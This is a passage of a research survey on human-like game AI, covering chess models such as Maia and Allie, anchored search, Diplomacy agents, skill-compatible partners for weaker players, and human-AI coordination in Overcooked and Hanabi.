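Nine separate networks each have to learn chess from scratch. Skill conditioning avoids this by giving one network the player's skill level as an input. The network in *Maia-2* (2024) has a learned list of numbers, or embedding, for each of 11 rating bands. It turns the position into a set of features, then uses the player's and opponent's embeddings to set how much weight each feature gets, a mechanism called skill-aware attention. The network can therefore make different predictions for the same position at 1100 and 1900, while using the same general knowledge of chess for both.

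The newest model in the family, Maia-3, improves on this considerably. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes its network, which treats each of the 64 squares as a separate unit and learns which squares matter to each other in a given position. If there is a rook on the board, for example, the network can link squares that are a rook's move apart. Its input is the current position, the seven before it, and the ratings of both players. Maia-3 represents a rating by mixing one "weak" and one "strong" embedding in proportion to it, so that 1500 on its scale of 0 to 5000 is 70% weak and 30% strong. Because this replaces rating bands, a player who improves from 1390 to 1410 meets almost the same opponent.

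The researchers trained the model on blitz games played on Lichess from January 2023 to July 2025. In blitz, each player has only a few minutes for all their moves. Most Lichess players have middling ratings, so the researchers resampled the games to represent all levels equally. They tested the model on 884,049 positions from 2022 blitz games, again excluding early moves and moves made in time trouble. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) compiled this test set in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* for their chess program, Allie, which learns from sequences of moves roughly as a language model learns from text.

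| Model | Parameters | Search | Human moves matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, using the nearest of the nine models | 92 million in total | No | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | No | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 175 billion | No | 53.7% |
| Allie | 355 million | No | 55.7% |
| Allie | 355 million | Yes | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, smallest version | 5 million | No | 55.4% |
| Maia-3 | 79 million | No | 57.1% |

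Part of the gain comes from the previous positions, which raised accuracy from 54.0% to 55.4% in the smallest Maia-3. The earlier moves help because they carry information about the person, such as a plan already under way, even though the best move in chess hardly ever depends on how the position arose. They helped most with weaker players.

Move-prediction accuracy seems to level off at around 50% for players of low and intermediate skill. Monroe and colleagues suggest that these players are easy to model but inconsistent, so a better network has little more to learn about them. Strong players are more consistent, but they have deeper reasons for their moves. For them, Maia-3 improved on earlier models without search by up to 5 percentage points.

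The same network design has also made an engine stronger. The researchers trained a larger version on Leela's self-play games instead of human games, which raised Leela's rating by more than 100 points. Leela engines with this design beat Stockfish in several online tournaments. Very similar networks can be superhuman or human-like, depending on whose moves they are trained to predict.

### Copying one player

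Two people with the same rating can play very differently. The earlier method imitated one person by training Maia further on that person's games, but it needed about 5,000 of them. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) estimates that playing so many games takes around 1,000 hours, and fewer than 1% of Lichess players have done it.

Their system, Maia4All, needs about 20 games from a new player. The researchers first retrain Maia-2 on "prototype" players with long records, giving each one a separate embedding. A second network then finds the prototypes whose games are most similar to the new player's. A weighted average of their embeddings becomes the new player's starting embedding, and a last round of training adjusts only that embedding to fit the new player's moves.

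With 20 games from each new player, accuracy rose by a little under 2 percentage points over Maia-2, to 53.2%. Adjusting Maia-2 directly on the same games gained less than half a point. Some of the remaining error is unavoidable because the same person may choose differently when a position comes up again, and this limits how much accuracy can improve. Twenty games do contain plenty of information about who is playing, since the matching network used that many to pick the right player out of 1,100 candidates 89% of the time.

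### Why a copy can be weaker than the original

A program can match many of a player's moves and still win less often than that player. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) point out that the Maia model trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 is clearly weaker than those players, except in the fastest games. Similarly, in Go, networks trained on top players' games had not got past the middle of the expert range on public servers.

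The likely reason is that strong players calculate. They check how the opponent could reply, and sometimes reject the move that first looked natural. A network without search has to choose a move in one pass. This also explains the exception for the fastest games, in which people have little time to calculate and must rely on intuition too.

Move-matching accuracy barely reflects this weakness, because a few bad moves can decide a game while hardly changing the accuracy. Suppose an imitation makes a losing blunder on 2% of its moves, in positions where the human would have seen the danger. These blunders lower its accuracy by at most 2 percentage points, but over a 40-move game it has a 55% chance of making at least one.

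Copying can also make a program stronger than the people it copies. The weakest Maia models seem to outperform the players they imitate if they always choose the move a human would most likely play. Weaker players make many mistakes, but often different ones, so the most popular move can be sound even when many players go wrong.

### Search anchored to human play

Jacob and colleagues give the program the ability to calculate but penalize it for moving away from human play. Let $\tau(a)$ be the probability that a person would choose action $a$, as an imitation network estimates it. Let $v(a)$ be the value that search assigns to the action, and $\pi(a)$ the probability with which the program will choose it. The program picks $\pi$ to maximize

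$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,v(a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

The first sum is the expected value. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the program's policy from the human one, which is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the program puts more weight on actions that people rarely choose. λ sets how heavily this divergence is penalized.

This problem has a neat solution. If the program raises the probability of action $a$ slightly, the objective changes at a rate of $v(a) - \lambda\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)} - \lambda$. At the maximum, this rate has to be the same for every action, because otherwise the program could gain by shifting some probability from one action to another. So $\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$ must equal $v(a)/\lambda$ plus a constant, which gives

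$$\pi(a) = \frac{\tau(a)\,e^{v(a)/\lambda}}{\sum_b \tau(b)\,e^{v(b)/\lambda}}$$

The program multiplies the human probability of each action by a factor that grows with the action's value. If the human probabilities were all equal, this would be the temperature rule for deliberate errors, with λ as the temperature. Because they differ, the program is more likely to choose moves that people find plausible.

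Suppose a position has two reasonable moves. People choose the first 90% of the time, and its expected score is 0.50. They choose the second, an engine move, 10% of the time, and its expected score is 0.60. The difference in expected score multiplies the odds of the engine move by $e^{0.10/0.1}$ (about 2.7) when λ is 0.1, and by $e^5$ (about 148) when λ is 0.02.

| λ | Probability of the engine move | Expected score |
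|---|---|---|
| Very large (pure imitation) | 10% | 0.510 |
| 1 | 11% | 0.511 |
| 0.1 | 23% | 0.523 |
| 0.02 | 94% | 0.594 |

The penalty makes the program much less likely to play an almost unheard-of move than an unusual one. If only one person in 10,000 would choose the engine move, the program with λ at 0.02 plays it 1.5% of the time. It never plays a move to which the human model gives zero probability, however good the move is.

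In chess and Go, a standard method called Monte Carlo tree search already does something close to this. It explores many possible continuations, favouring moves that a neural network rates as likely and moves that have turned out well so far. If the network was trained to imitate human players, as Maia was, the search approximately solves the problem above with the two policies swapped in the penalty. One setting controls how strongly the penalty keeps the search close to human play.

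Jacob and colleagues added a small search of 50 continuations per move to three Maia models. At the best setting, the 1900 model correctly predicted 54.3% of moves by players of that rating, up from 53.2% without search. When the search gave too little weight to human-like moves, accuracy fell to 52.4%. In Go, the best setting raised accuracy on professional games from 57.8% to 58.5%. Search also made the programs much stronger. Some settings won more than 90% of games against the same network without search while still predicting people's moves better. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had found that search lowered Maia's accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, but they hadn't tuned the search to stay close to human moves.

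Accuracy rose by only 0.2 percentage points for players rated 1100, which fits the explanation that stronger players calculate more. Adding a little calculation to a model of someone who calculates a lot makes the model better and more human, but adding too much makes the program start to find moves that no person would.

### Diplomacy

Playing like a person matters even more to a program's results when it needs others to cooperate. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War. They write their orders in secret, and all the orders take effect at once. A player can rarely advance without help from a neighbour. In the "no-press" version, the players cannot talk, so they have to show through their moves whom they want to work with.

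In 2021, Bakhtin and other researchers at Meta trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play and found that its strategy was incompatible with those of agents that had learned from human games. Like the B-player in the two-choice game, DORA had learned habits that suited copies of itself. Jacob and colleagues later measured how well it predicted people's orders, and it got only 29.1% right. A related agent that began self-play from a human policy got 37.8%. Starting from human games evidently isn't enough to keep an agent playing like a person if later training can change how it plays.

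Jacob and colleagues applied their penalty to this game too. All the players move at once, so the value of an order depends on what the others do. To account for this, their algorithm simulates many rounds of play. In each round, it draws likely orders for every player, updates its estimate of how well each candidate order does against them, and recomputes each player's policy from the formula above. The final policy is the average over all the rounds.

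With λ at 0.1, the agent predicted human orders about as well as pure imitation but scored 1.4 times as much against six imitation agents. With λ at 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than search with no penalty and predicted people about 6% better. In a pool of eight kinds of agent, where an equal share of a game is 14.3%, the anchored agent averaged 32.9%, unanchored search 31.3% and imitation 7.9%. The 1.6-point margin over unanchored search is small given the uncertainty of about 0.7 points in each score. All the opponents were programs, though several had learned from people.

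In 2022, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues added the human anchor to self-play training itself and tested two of the resulting agents in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Both agents had a higher average score than every person who played more than two games. In the same year, Meta's Cicero combined anchored planning with a language model to play the full version of Diplomacy, including negotiation. It scored more than twice the human average in an anonymous online league. All of these agents were built to win, and human data helped because winning depended on what people would do.

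### Strength, thinking time and resignation

Allie applies anchored search to chess and has been tested against people. It was trained on 91 million blitz games, and in each position it predicts the next move, how long a person would think about it, and who will win. Resigning is one of the moves it can choose.

The longer Allie predicts a person would think about a position, the more continuations it explores. It barely searches where people usually reply at once, and it averages 50 continuations per move. Zhang and colleagues compared this with a version that always explores 50 and a version with no search, across 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people on Lichess. Every version was designed to play at its opponent's level, so one that did this perfectly would win about half its games against anyone.

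| Version of Allie | Average error in matching the opponent's rating | Playing strength against opponents rated 2500 | Human moves matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 127 points | 2136 | 55.7% |
| Same search for every move | 80 points | 2318 | 55.9% |
| Search by predicted thinking time | 49 points | 2528 | 55.9% |

Against the strongest opponents, the first and last versions differ by almost 400 rating points, yet their move-matching accuracy is nearly identical. Accuracy alone would not have shown a designer that one of them would lose badly to strong players. Spreading the search evenly also left the program about 200 points short, even with the same average amount of computing, because it needed to search hard in the positions where people think hard.

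Maia-3, which uses no search, predicts strong players better than Allie does, so it is now less clear whether calculation has to be a separate step. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) tests what search can still add. Its model takes the 16 moves that Maia-3 rates most likely, has Stockfish evaluate each one, and learns how to adjust their probabilities. The improvement, measured by how much probability the model gave to the moves people played, was below 1% for ratings from 2500 to 2800 but rose sharply at higher ratings. For blitz players rated over 3000, accuracy went from 60.1% to 66.1%. The gain was especially large where Maia-3's top move had a tactical flaw that the human avoided, so calculation does seem to be what Maia-3 was missing.

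This is one author's preprint, with only 105 players in the top band. Before filtering, at least 76% of the data above 3000 came from accounts that Lichess had labelled as engines or flagged for breaking its rules, so a model trained on those games without checking them could learn to imitate machines instead of people. Carlson found the same benefit from search in Go, starting from a human-imitation network made for the engine KataGo. That network predicts human moves for a given strength and historical era, and KataGo can use it in its search to play very well in a human style.

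Thinking time matters separately from move choice. Suppose a program plays exactly the moves of a 1500-rated person but takes two seconds over every one, whether it is recapturing a piece or finding a difficult sacrifice. Its move-matching accuracy would be perfect, but its opponent would notice within a few minutes that something was wrong.

Allie's predicted times had a correlation of about 0.70 with real ones, although they tended to be too short. It resigned in 86% of the positions where the human did, and in only 0.1% of those where the human played on. But players complained that it sometimes took a long time to move when there was only one reasonable move. The correlation can be good on average despite such lapses, which human opponents find very odd.

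### Variety

A program can score higher on move-matching accuracy by playing less like people do. In the earlier position, 60% of players capture a pawn and 40% retreat a knight. A program that always captures matches 60% of the players' moves. A second program captures 60% of the time and retreats 40% of the time, just as the players do, but it matches only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. Opponents may well prefer the second program, since they won't face the same game every time.

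A better measure is the probability the model gave to the move actually played. Researchers often report it as perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely moves that would leave the model just as uncertain. If a model gives the knight retreat no chance and someone plays it, the model's perplexity is infinite. In tests by Tang and colleagues, Maia and Maia-2 differed by only about 0.1 percentage points in accuracy, but perplexity fell from 5.5 to 4.5 because Maia-2 was much better at predicting the range of human choices.

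In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) question whether matching individual moves is the right way to judge style. They adapted Maia-2 to 16 leading players of the 20th century, such as Fischer and Kasparov, and then added search. Search cut the average move-matching accuracy from 45.5% to 26.3%, but on the researchers' own measure of style it brought the program closer to the players, reducing the distance from 0.141 to 0.101. For comparison, two sets of games by the same player were about 0.046 apart.

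Their measure maps each move and its surrounding position to a point on a two-dimensional map, divides the map into a 15 by 15 grid, and compares how often the player's and the program's moves fall in each square. The measure distinguishes the 16 players, so it captures something real. But the grid is coarse enough that many different moves land in the same square, and the researchers acknowledge that search may simply have smoothed out the distribution. The program chooses a different move from Kasparov nearly three times out of four, so crediting it with his style would require stronger evidence.

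### Playing for human mistakes

A program can also make use of human habits without sharing them. The developers of Leela Chess Zero have built "odds" versions, which start the game without one of their pieces and still try to beat people. An ordinary engine is poorly suited to this because it assumes the opponent will always find the best reply. If it starts without a queen, it rates every move as almost equally hopeless, and it may then trade pieces and play quietly into a lost endgame.

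Suppose such an engine has a choice between a safe move and a trap. The safe move gives it an expected score of 0.05 whatever the opponent does. The trap gives it 0.02 if the opponent finds the one good reply and 0.50 otherwise. The safe move is better against perfect play. But if a person finds the reply 70% of the time, the trap's expected score is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.164, more than three times that of the safe move, so an engine that allows for human error will set the trap.

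The human model here describes the opponent, so the engine's own moves need not look human. The engine may play as unlike a person as ever and only get better at steering people into positions they handle badly. Like always throwing paper against someone who favours rock, this approach does worse against a perfect player, but that hardly matters when the engine is already a queen down. A good model of human mistakes can therefore be used to build either a patient sparring partner or an engine that sets traps, and researchers can also use it to stand in for a weaker human teammate.

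### Do people enjoy it more?

Many developers of human-like engines hope that people will enjoy playing them, but there is little direct evidence that people do. Zhang and colleagues invited players to fill in a survey after each game against Allie, and many of the comments were positive. One player liked that Allie made human mistakes instead of the absurd ones of a weakened Stockfish, and another felt that it was really like playing a person. Other players repeatedly mentioned blunders late in the game.

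Those complaints are odd, because Allie predicts human moves more accurately towards the end of a game. Perhaps people also blunder late, and players are less forgiving when a program does it. All the players knew they were facing a bot, which may itself have made the games less enjoyable. Zhang and colleagues recommend a test in which players don't know whether their opponent is a person or a program of similar strength.

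Allie was also well matched to most of its opponents, and that alone could have made the games enjoyable. To separate the effect of human-like play from that of even matching, researchers would have to have the same players face a human-like engine and a weakened one that beat them equally often, without telling them which was which, and ask after each game how much they enjoyed it.

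## Strong players with weaker partners

A program that can predict a weaker player's mistakes can use those predictions to help that player as well as to beat them. Skill-compatibility is the ability to act so that a weaker partner who takes over can still do well. It differs from strength because an engine normally picks a move on the assumption that equally good moves will follow. The move it ranks highest may therefore be a bad choice if a club player has to make the next one.

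### A brilliant move or a safe one

Suppose a strong player has two moves to choose from, and its partner will make the team's next move. The brilliant move wins the game, worth 1, if the partner finds the follow-up, and loses, worth 0, if the partner misses it. The safe move gives an expected score of 0.7 whatever the partner does. If the partner finds the follow-up with probability $q$, the brilliant move is worth

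$$q \times 1 + (1-q) \times 0 = q$$

so it is right only if the partner finds the follow-up more than 70% of the time. An engine that expects to make every move itself sets $q$ at 1 and always plays the brilliant move.

The answer changes if the partners divide the moves differently. Suppose a coin flip decides which partner moves next, and the strong player always finds the follow-up. The team then finds it with probability $0.5 + 0.5q$, and the brilliant move is right whenever $q$ is above 0.4.

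Many brilliant moves need several accurate follow-ups, and the chances multiply. Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, models this with a simple formula. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the best and second-best move in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The chance that a player finds the best move is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta/\Delta_0}}$$

where $\Delta_0$ is about 100 for a beginner, 50 for an intermediate player and 10 for an expert. If the best move is always half a pawn better than the next one, the formula gives these chances:

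| Partner | Finds one best move | Finds two in a row | Finds four in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| Intermediate | 73% | 53% | 29% |
| Expert | 99% | 99% | 97% |

With the payoffs above, a strong player should never play the brilliant move with this beginner, should play it with the intermediate partner only if it needs one follow-up, and can play it with the expert even if it needs four.

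The formula probably overestimates the chance of finding the best move, since it considers only the two best moves and so never gives even a beginner less than a 50% chance. Barthelemy also set the three skill levels from rough estimates and did not test the model on people. Even so, in games from a 2023 world championship, the model's beginners would find every best move in a line of eight half-moves (four by each side) only about once in 64 to 128 attempts. Real beginners would rarely reach such positions in their own games, but they may well consult an engine about them.

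### Tag teams, and hand and brain

Hamade and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* using two versions of chess. In each, a strong engine and a weak one play as a team against another such pair. The weak partners, or juniors, are Maia models, which were trained to predict human moves, and the standard strong partner is Leela. The experiment is a controlled demonstration between programs, with no human players.

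In the tag team, a coin flip before each move decides whether the strong or the weak engine plays it, so the strong engine may not get to complete a sequence of moves it starts. It has only a one in eight chance of making all of its team's next three moves.

In "hand and brain", a chess variant that people also play, the brain names a type of piece, such as a knight or a rook, and the hand chooses a move with a piece of that type. Here the strong engine is the brain and the weak one is the hand.

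An ordinary engine in the brain's role would name the piece that makes its own best move. Suppose that move is a knight sacrifice with an expected score of 0.9. If the brain names the knight, the hand finds the sacrifice only 30% of the time and otherwise plays knight moves worth 0.4, which averages 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55. If the brain names the rook, the hand plays a move worth 0.7 in 80% of cases and one worth 0.6 in the rest, which averages 0.68. The brain should therefore name the rook, even though the best move is the knight sacrifice.

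### Three ways to build the strong partner

Hamade and colleagues built three kinds of strong partner, which they called Tree, Expector and Attuned.

Tree searches through possible continuations using Maia's network, the model of the weak partner, to predict likely moves and estimate who is winning. The search therefore favours positions that turn out well when everyone plays roughly like the weak partner. This is crude, because strong engines make half of the moves in a tag-team game, but Tree needs no other model.

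Expector takes account of who might move next, but looks only a short way ahead. Suppose it looks one move ahead for each side in the tag team. After its own move, one coin flip decides whether the strong or the weak opponent replies, and another decides whether Expector or its junior answers. That gives four equally likely cases. If $v_{ij}(a)$ is the value of the position after move $a$, a reply by opponent $i$ and an answer by team member $j$, the move is worth

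$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} v_{ij}(a)$$

and Expector picks the move with the highest average. For hand and brain, the same kind of calculation averages over the moves that the junior might make with each piece, as in the knight and rook example. Expector therefore needs good predictions of what the other players will do.

Attuned learns through self-play with its weaker partner, the junior, so its training games include the junior's mistakes. A move that leaves the junior in trouble tends to lose the game, so training makes such moves less likely. The designer doesn't have to write down how the junior behaves, but the junior must be able to play an enormous number of games, which rules out training directly with a person.

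### Weaker engines, stronger teams

In the tag team, Expector and its junior took about 66% of the points against Leela and its junior. In hand and brain, Tree's team took about 60%. These scores correspond to Elo advantages of roughly 115 and 70 points, which are large gains from changing only the strong partner.

The winning teams' advantage must come from how the strong partner's choices affect the weaker players, since both sides had the same weak engine as the junior partner and the new engines are weaker than Leela in ordinary games. Tree scored only about 0.5% against Leela, which would put it about 920 rating points behind.

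Hamade and colleagues measured two such effects: the strong partner tricks the weaker opponent into mistakes, and it helps its own junior avoid them. It can help directly, as when the brain names a piece that has no bad moves, or indirectly, as when an exchange of queens leaves the junior with an easier position several moves later.

An engine that sets traps for the opposing junior wins more games without being any easier to work with, and the 66% includes whatever it gained that way. In a task with no opponent, such as fixing a computer program together, only its help to its partner would carry over. So these scores show that a strong player can adapt to weaker ones, but they overstate how much it helps its partner.

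Leela alone would almost certainly beat any of these teams, so one might also ask why the weak partner should play at all. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a survey of chess research, distinguishes two relevant standards. Augmentation means that a person does better with a system's help than alone. Synergy means that the pair does better than either member would alone. Skill-compatibility is a way to compare strong partners when the weaker partner has to take part, as a learner or a person legally responsible for a decision might, and it implies neither augmentation nor synergy.

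### Handing a position to a person

Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) ran the closest later test with people in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*. They asked which single move a program should make for a person who must then finish the game. An engine picks the move that leads to the best position under perfect play. Their alternative, Valuemax, picks the move that leads to the position with the highest $V_h(s)$, where $V_h(s)$ is the score a player can expect from position $s$ when they play on in their usual way. This is the same choice between a brilliant move and a safe one, but with a learned model in place of the known value of $q$.

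To estimate $V_h$, the researchers retrained a Leela network on 256 million positions from Lichess games, with the players' ratings as an input. They first tested the idea in simulation, using 100,000 random positions for each of five ratings. For players rated 800, Valuemax moves raised the win rate by over 2 percentage points more than Stockfish's moves did. For players rated 2400, the difference was only about 0.3 points, since stronger players are better at following up an engine's move.

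Differences this small would take tens of thousands of games to detect with real players. The researchers therefore picked 100 positions in which their model predicted that Valuemax would beat both Stockfish's choice and ordinary human play by at least 20 points. They recruited 20 members of local chess clubs. Each played 30 games from these positions against a program imitating players of similar strength. Ten games began after a Valuemax move, ten after a Stockfish move and ten after a human move, in random order. Each side had three minutes plus two seconds a move.

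Below a rating of 2000, players did significantly better after Valuemax moves than after either alternative. At the lowest level, the gap between Valuemax and Stockfish was more than 35 points. The strongest players did equally well after both, although the model had predicted a gap of at least 20 points for them too.

This is good evidence that an engine's best move can be the wrong one when a person has to continue the game. It doesn't show how often that happens, because the positions were chosen to favour Valuemax, and the simulated benefit in random positions was small. Only seven players were rated above 2000, so the lack of an effect at that level is also uncertain. The program also imposed its move, whereas people can ignore a suggestion.

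In the tag team, the strong player makes about half of the moves, far more than a single one. Narayanan and colleagues also simulated games with repeated help. For players rated 800, Valuemax's help worked better than Stockfish's even when the program chose half of their moves. For players rated 2400, Valuemax's help worked better only up to about 5% of moves, and Stockfish's worked better above that.

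The brilliant-or-safe example shows why. If the strong player makes the next move with probability 0.8, the team finds the follow-up at least 80% of the time, so the brilliant move is right even if the partner never finds the follow-up. Valuemax does not account for this because it evaluates every position as if the person will play the rest of the game alone. Expector allows for its own later turns, so it would not make this particular mistake.

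### People as the hand and as the brain

In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025), 21 participants rated from 400 to 2200 each played a full game of hand and brain with a Maia model fixed at 1500. They chose before every move whether to be the hand or the brain, and did not know how strong Maia was. The study didn't include any of the specially built partners, but it shows how people behave in a game that Hamade and colleagues had tested only with programs.

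After Maia made a few bad moves, some participants took the brain's role more often and, on their own, started naming pieces that gave Maia little chance to go wrong. One player switched to this approach after an early Maia move lost a knight. A person who distrusts a partner may therefore protect the team much as Expector does, without a mathematical model of the partner.

When Maia named a surprising piece, some participants wondered whether it had a deeper plan, and one became convinced that it was playing badly on purpose. Participants' average trust in Maia was 3 on a scale from 0 to 6, though the teams won 13 games, drew 4 and lost 4.

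A Maia model playing the hand infers nothing from the brain's choice of piece, though a person might. If a strong brain names the rook only because the rook has no bad moves, a human hand may waste time looking for a clever rook move or start to doubt the partner. A brain tuned on Maia could therefore work less well with people, even if Maia predicted their ordinary moves perfectly.

A larger experiment gave people several options instead of one type of piece. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, built a game in which a player puts out a fire spreading across a forest of 100 tiles, one burning tile at a time. A program scores the burning tiles on a scale from 0 to 1, and the player can pick only a tile that scores within a set distance $\varepsilon$ of the best. At $\varepsilon = 0$, the program effectively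 makes the decision, and at $\varepsilon = 1$ the player can choose freely. (The program adds a little random noise to the scores, so that the results change smoothly with $\varepsilon$.)

The 1,600 participants played 16,000 games at many values of $\varepsilon$. People did best with $\varepsilon$ around 0.1, which removes the worst options but often leaves more than one to choose from. At that setting, they did about 30% better than people with a free choice and 2.3% better than the program alone. By the survey's standards, the first gain is augmentation and the second is synergy.

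The second gain is small, and the researchers chose the best setting using the same games in which they measured it, which tends to exaggerate the gain. Straitouri and colleagues also acknowledge that the game is a toy. Still, the study is direct evidence that a stronger program can help people by limiting their choices, much as a good brain limits the hand in hand-and-brain chess. People didn't have to judge when to trust the program, because the worst options were unavailable.

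### Passing on unfinished reasoning

The gap between strength and skill-compatibility also appears in language models. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected the step-by-step reasoning that 12 openly available models wrote while solving problems in mathematics, science and logic. They cut each solution off at various points and gave the first part to a much smaller model to see whether it could reach the right answer. Each larger model's score was the smaller model's average accuracy across the cut-off points.

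More accurate models tended to be somewhat less helpful, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate, GPT-OSS-120B, solved 81% of the problems but ranked 11th of 12 in helpfulness. A strong model can skip a step that a weaker one needs, just as an engine can leave its partner a position that only an engine can win. But Kimi-K2-Thinking was the most helpful model and had the third-highest accuracy, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. Its reasoning was long and repetitive, which may annoy a reader who already understands the problem.

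Roytburg and colleagues used only solutions that ended in the right answer, so they measured how usable good reasoning is, not how often a model misleads its partner. The partners were again programs, and a person might get lost in several thousand words of repetition that a small model can process without trouble.

In chess, the strong player hands over only a position, but in other work it can also leave notes. *Handoff Debt* (2026) studies programs that take over unfinished coding tasks from other programs. It defines handoff debt as the extra effort, such as repeating tests or rereading files, that the second program needs because the first passed on too little information. The experiments change only the information passed between the programs, keeping the half-finished code and both programs the same. This isolates the effect of communication, which the chess experiments leave out.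 A strong player that can explain a brilliant move to its partner may not have to avoid it.

### A good partner for whom?

The main objection to the chess experiments is that the junior was a program whose behaviour the designers knew. Tree and Expector could predict their partner exactly because they used the partner program itself as their model. Even the best Maia model predicts only about 57% of people's blitz moves, and people also get tired, learn and change how they play in response to a partner. An imperfect model can lead to errors such as the failed prediction for players rated above 2000, which apparently underestimated how well strong players could follow up Stockfish's moves.

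A move that helps one partner may not help another. In the brilliant-or-safe example, suppose half of all partners find the follow-up 95% of the time and the other half find it only 35% of the time. A strong player who can't tell them apart would average 0.65 with the brilliant move, so it should always play safe and score 0.7. A player who can tell them apart can play the brilliant move with the first group and the safe move with the second, averaging 0.825. But a program tuned to the first group and then paired with someone from the second would average 0.35, half of what it would score by playing safe.

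So a claim that a program is skill-compatible is incomplete without a description of the partner. Expector's 66% applies to one kind of partner and may not carry over to a person with the same rating but different weaknesses. The problem is even harder when the partner's habits are unknown.

Even a correct model of a partner can go out of date. Suppose a partner who used to find the follow-up 35% of the time studies the position and now finds it 80% of the time. The brilliant move is now the better choice, but a program that still uses the old figure will keep choosing the safe move. It will never correct the figure, because the safe move gives the partner no chance to try the follow-up.

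## Coordinating with a person the system has never met

The designers of the strong chess partners could use the weaker partner's own program to model it. A household robot or an AI teammate in an online game has no such model of the stranger it works with. Researchers use the term zero-shot coordination for working well with a partner the system never met in training, without practicing together first.

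### Habits that only a copy shares

Most of this research uses a simplified version of the commercial video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and deliver it, usually for 20 points. Each cook can step in four directions, stay put, or use whatever is in front of it. They share one score and cannot talk.

In a kitchen called Coordination Ring, the cooks walk around a narrow loop. Clockwise and counterclockwise work equally well as long as both cooks go the same way, so self-play training doesn't favor either direction. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained eight agents separately by self-play and compared what they did when holding an onion in the bottom left corner. Some tended to go up, which starts a clockwise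 lap, and others went right. Two cooks with opposite habits will keep blocking each other, even if each does well with a copy of itself.

Hanabi, a cooperative card game, depends on conventions even more. The team tries to lay out cards in five colours, each in order from 1 to 5. Players see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or use one of a few hint tokens to tell a teammate which of their cards have a certain colour or number. Because hints are scarce, good players read more into them than their literal meaning. Among people, a hint about a single card often means "play this now". Two copies of a system trained together could instead learn to use "red" as a signal to discard the oldest card, which would work perfectly between them but ruin a game with a partner who hadn't learned it.

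One remedy is to make arbitrary signals useless during training. "'Other-Play' for Zero-Shot Coordination" (2020) illustrates this with a game in which two players score only if they pull the same one of ten levers. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine, so two agents trained separately match only one time in nine and average 0.11 points. Other-Play shuffles the labels of the nine identical levers between the two players during training. They can then reliably coordinate only on the 0.9 lever, so the agent learns to pull it. In the card game Hanabi, the method shuffles the colours, so agents can't rely on a convention such as "red means discard".

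However, Other-Play removes only conventions that depend on interchangeable labels, and the designer has to know which labels those are. It also doesn't teach the agent what a person means by a hint. Researchers often test a method by pairing agents from separate training runs, which they call cross-play. A high cross-play score shows that agents trained with the method work well together, but it doesn't show that they can work with a person, who wasn't trained that way.

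### Practising with an imitation of people

Carroll and colleagues tried the most direct solution in 2019. They recorded people playing Overcooked together and trained a network to predict their actions, much as Maia predicts chess moves. They then used reinforcement learning to train an agent with this network as its partner. The agent played better with real people than agents trained by self-play did.

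This method needs recordings from the kitchen in question, and it assumes that future partners will behave like the recorded ones. Zhang, Liang and colleagues use a version of the data with just 86 games across five kitchens. An imitation based on so few games has little data on situations that people rarely reached, and an agent that explores during training will reach many of them.

Averaging over people can also produce a simulated partner unlike any of them. Suppose half of the recorded players always went clockwise and half always went counterclockwise. A network given only the current position learns to choose each direction half of the time, so its simulated cook may turn back halfway round the loop, which none of the real players did. By practising with this cook, the agent learns that a partner's direction so far doesn't predict where the partner will go next.

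### A population of partners

Fictitious Co-Play, which Strouse, McKee and colleagues introduced in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), needs no recordings of human play. The designer trains several agents separately by self-play, each from a different random start, and saves a fixed copy of each at the beginning, middle and end of its training. A new agent then trains with partners drawn at random from these copies. The finished copies follow different conventions, so the new agent can't rely on any one convention. The early copies play badly, so it also learns to cope with a partner who forgets the dishes. Strouse and colleagues found that people scored higher with this agent than with the other agents tested, and also preferred it.

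The method assumes that a person will resemble some stage of some training run, but separate runs may all end up with the same habits. A variant called Maximum Entropy Population (MEP) gives agents a bonus for actions that are unusual within the population, though this does not guarantee variety. Zhang, Liang and colleagues measured how much the agents' action probabilities differ in the same situation, with 0 meaning identical behaviour. In the kitchen called Forced Coordination, two of the eight MEP agents were almost identical, with a difference of only 0.005.

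How well an agent works with people depends on more than the variety of its training partners. Zhang, Liang and colleagues' method, Cross-Environment Co-Play, used a population no more varied by this measure than Fictitious Co-Play's (0.30 against 0.31), and much less varied than CoMeDi's (0.43). Yet their agent did better with people than agents trained on either of those populations. Its partners had learned to cook in a huge range of automatically generated kitchens, and the agent trained with them across those kitchens too.

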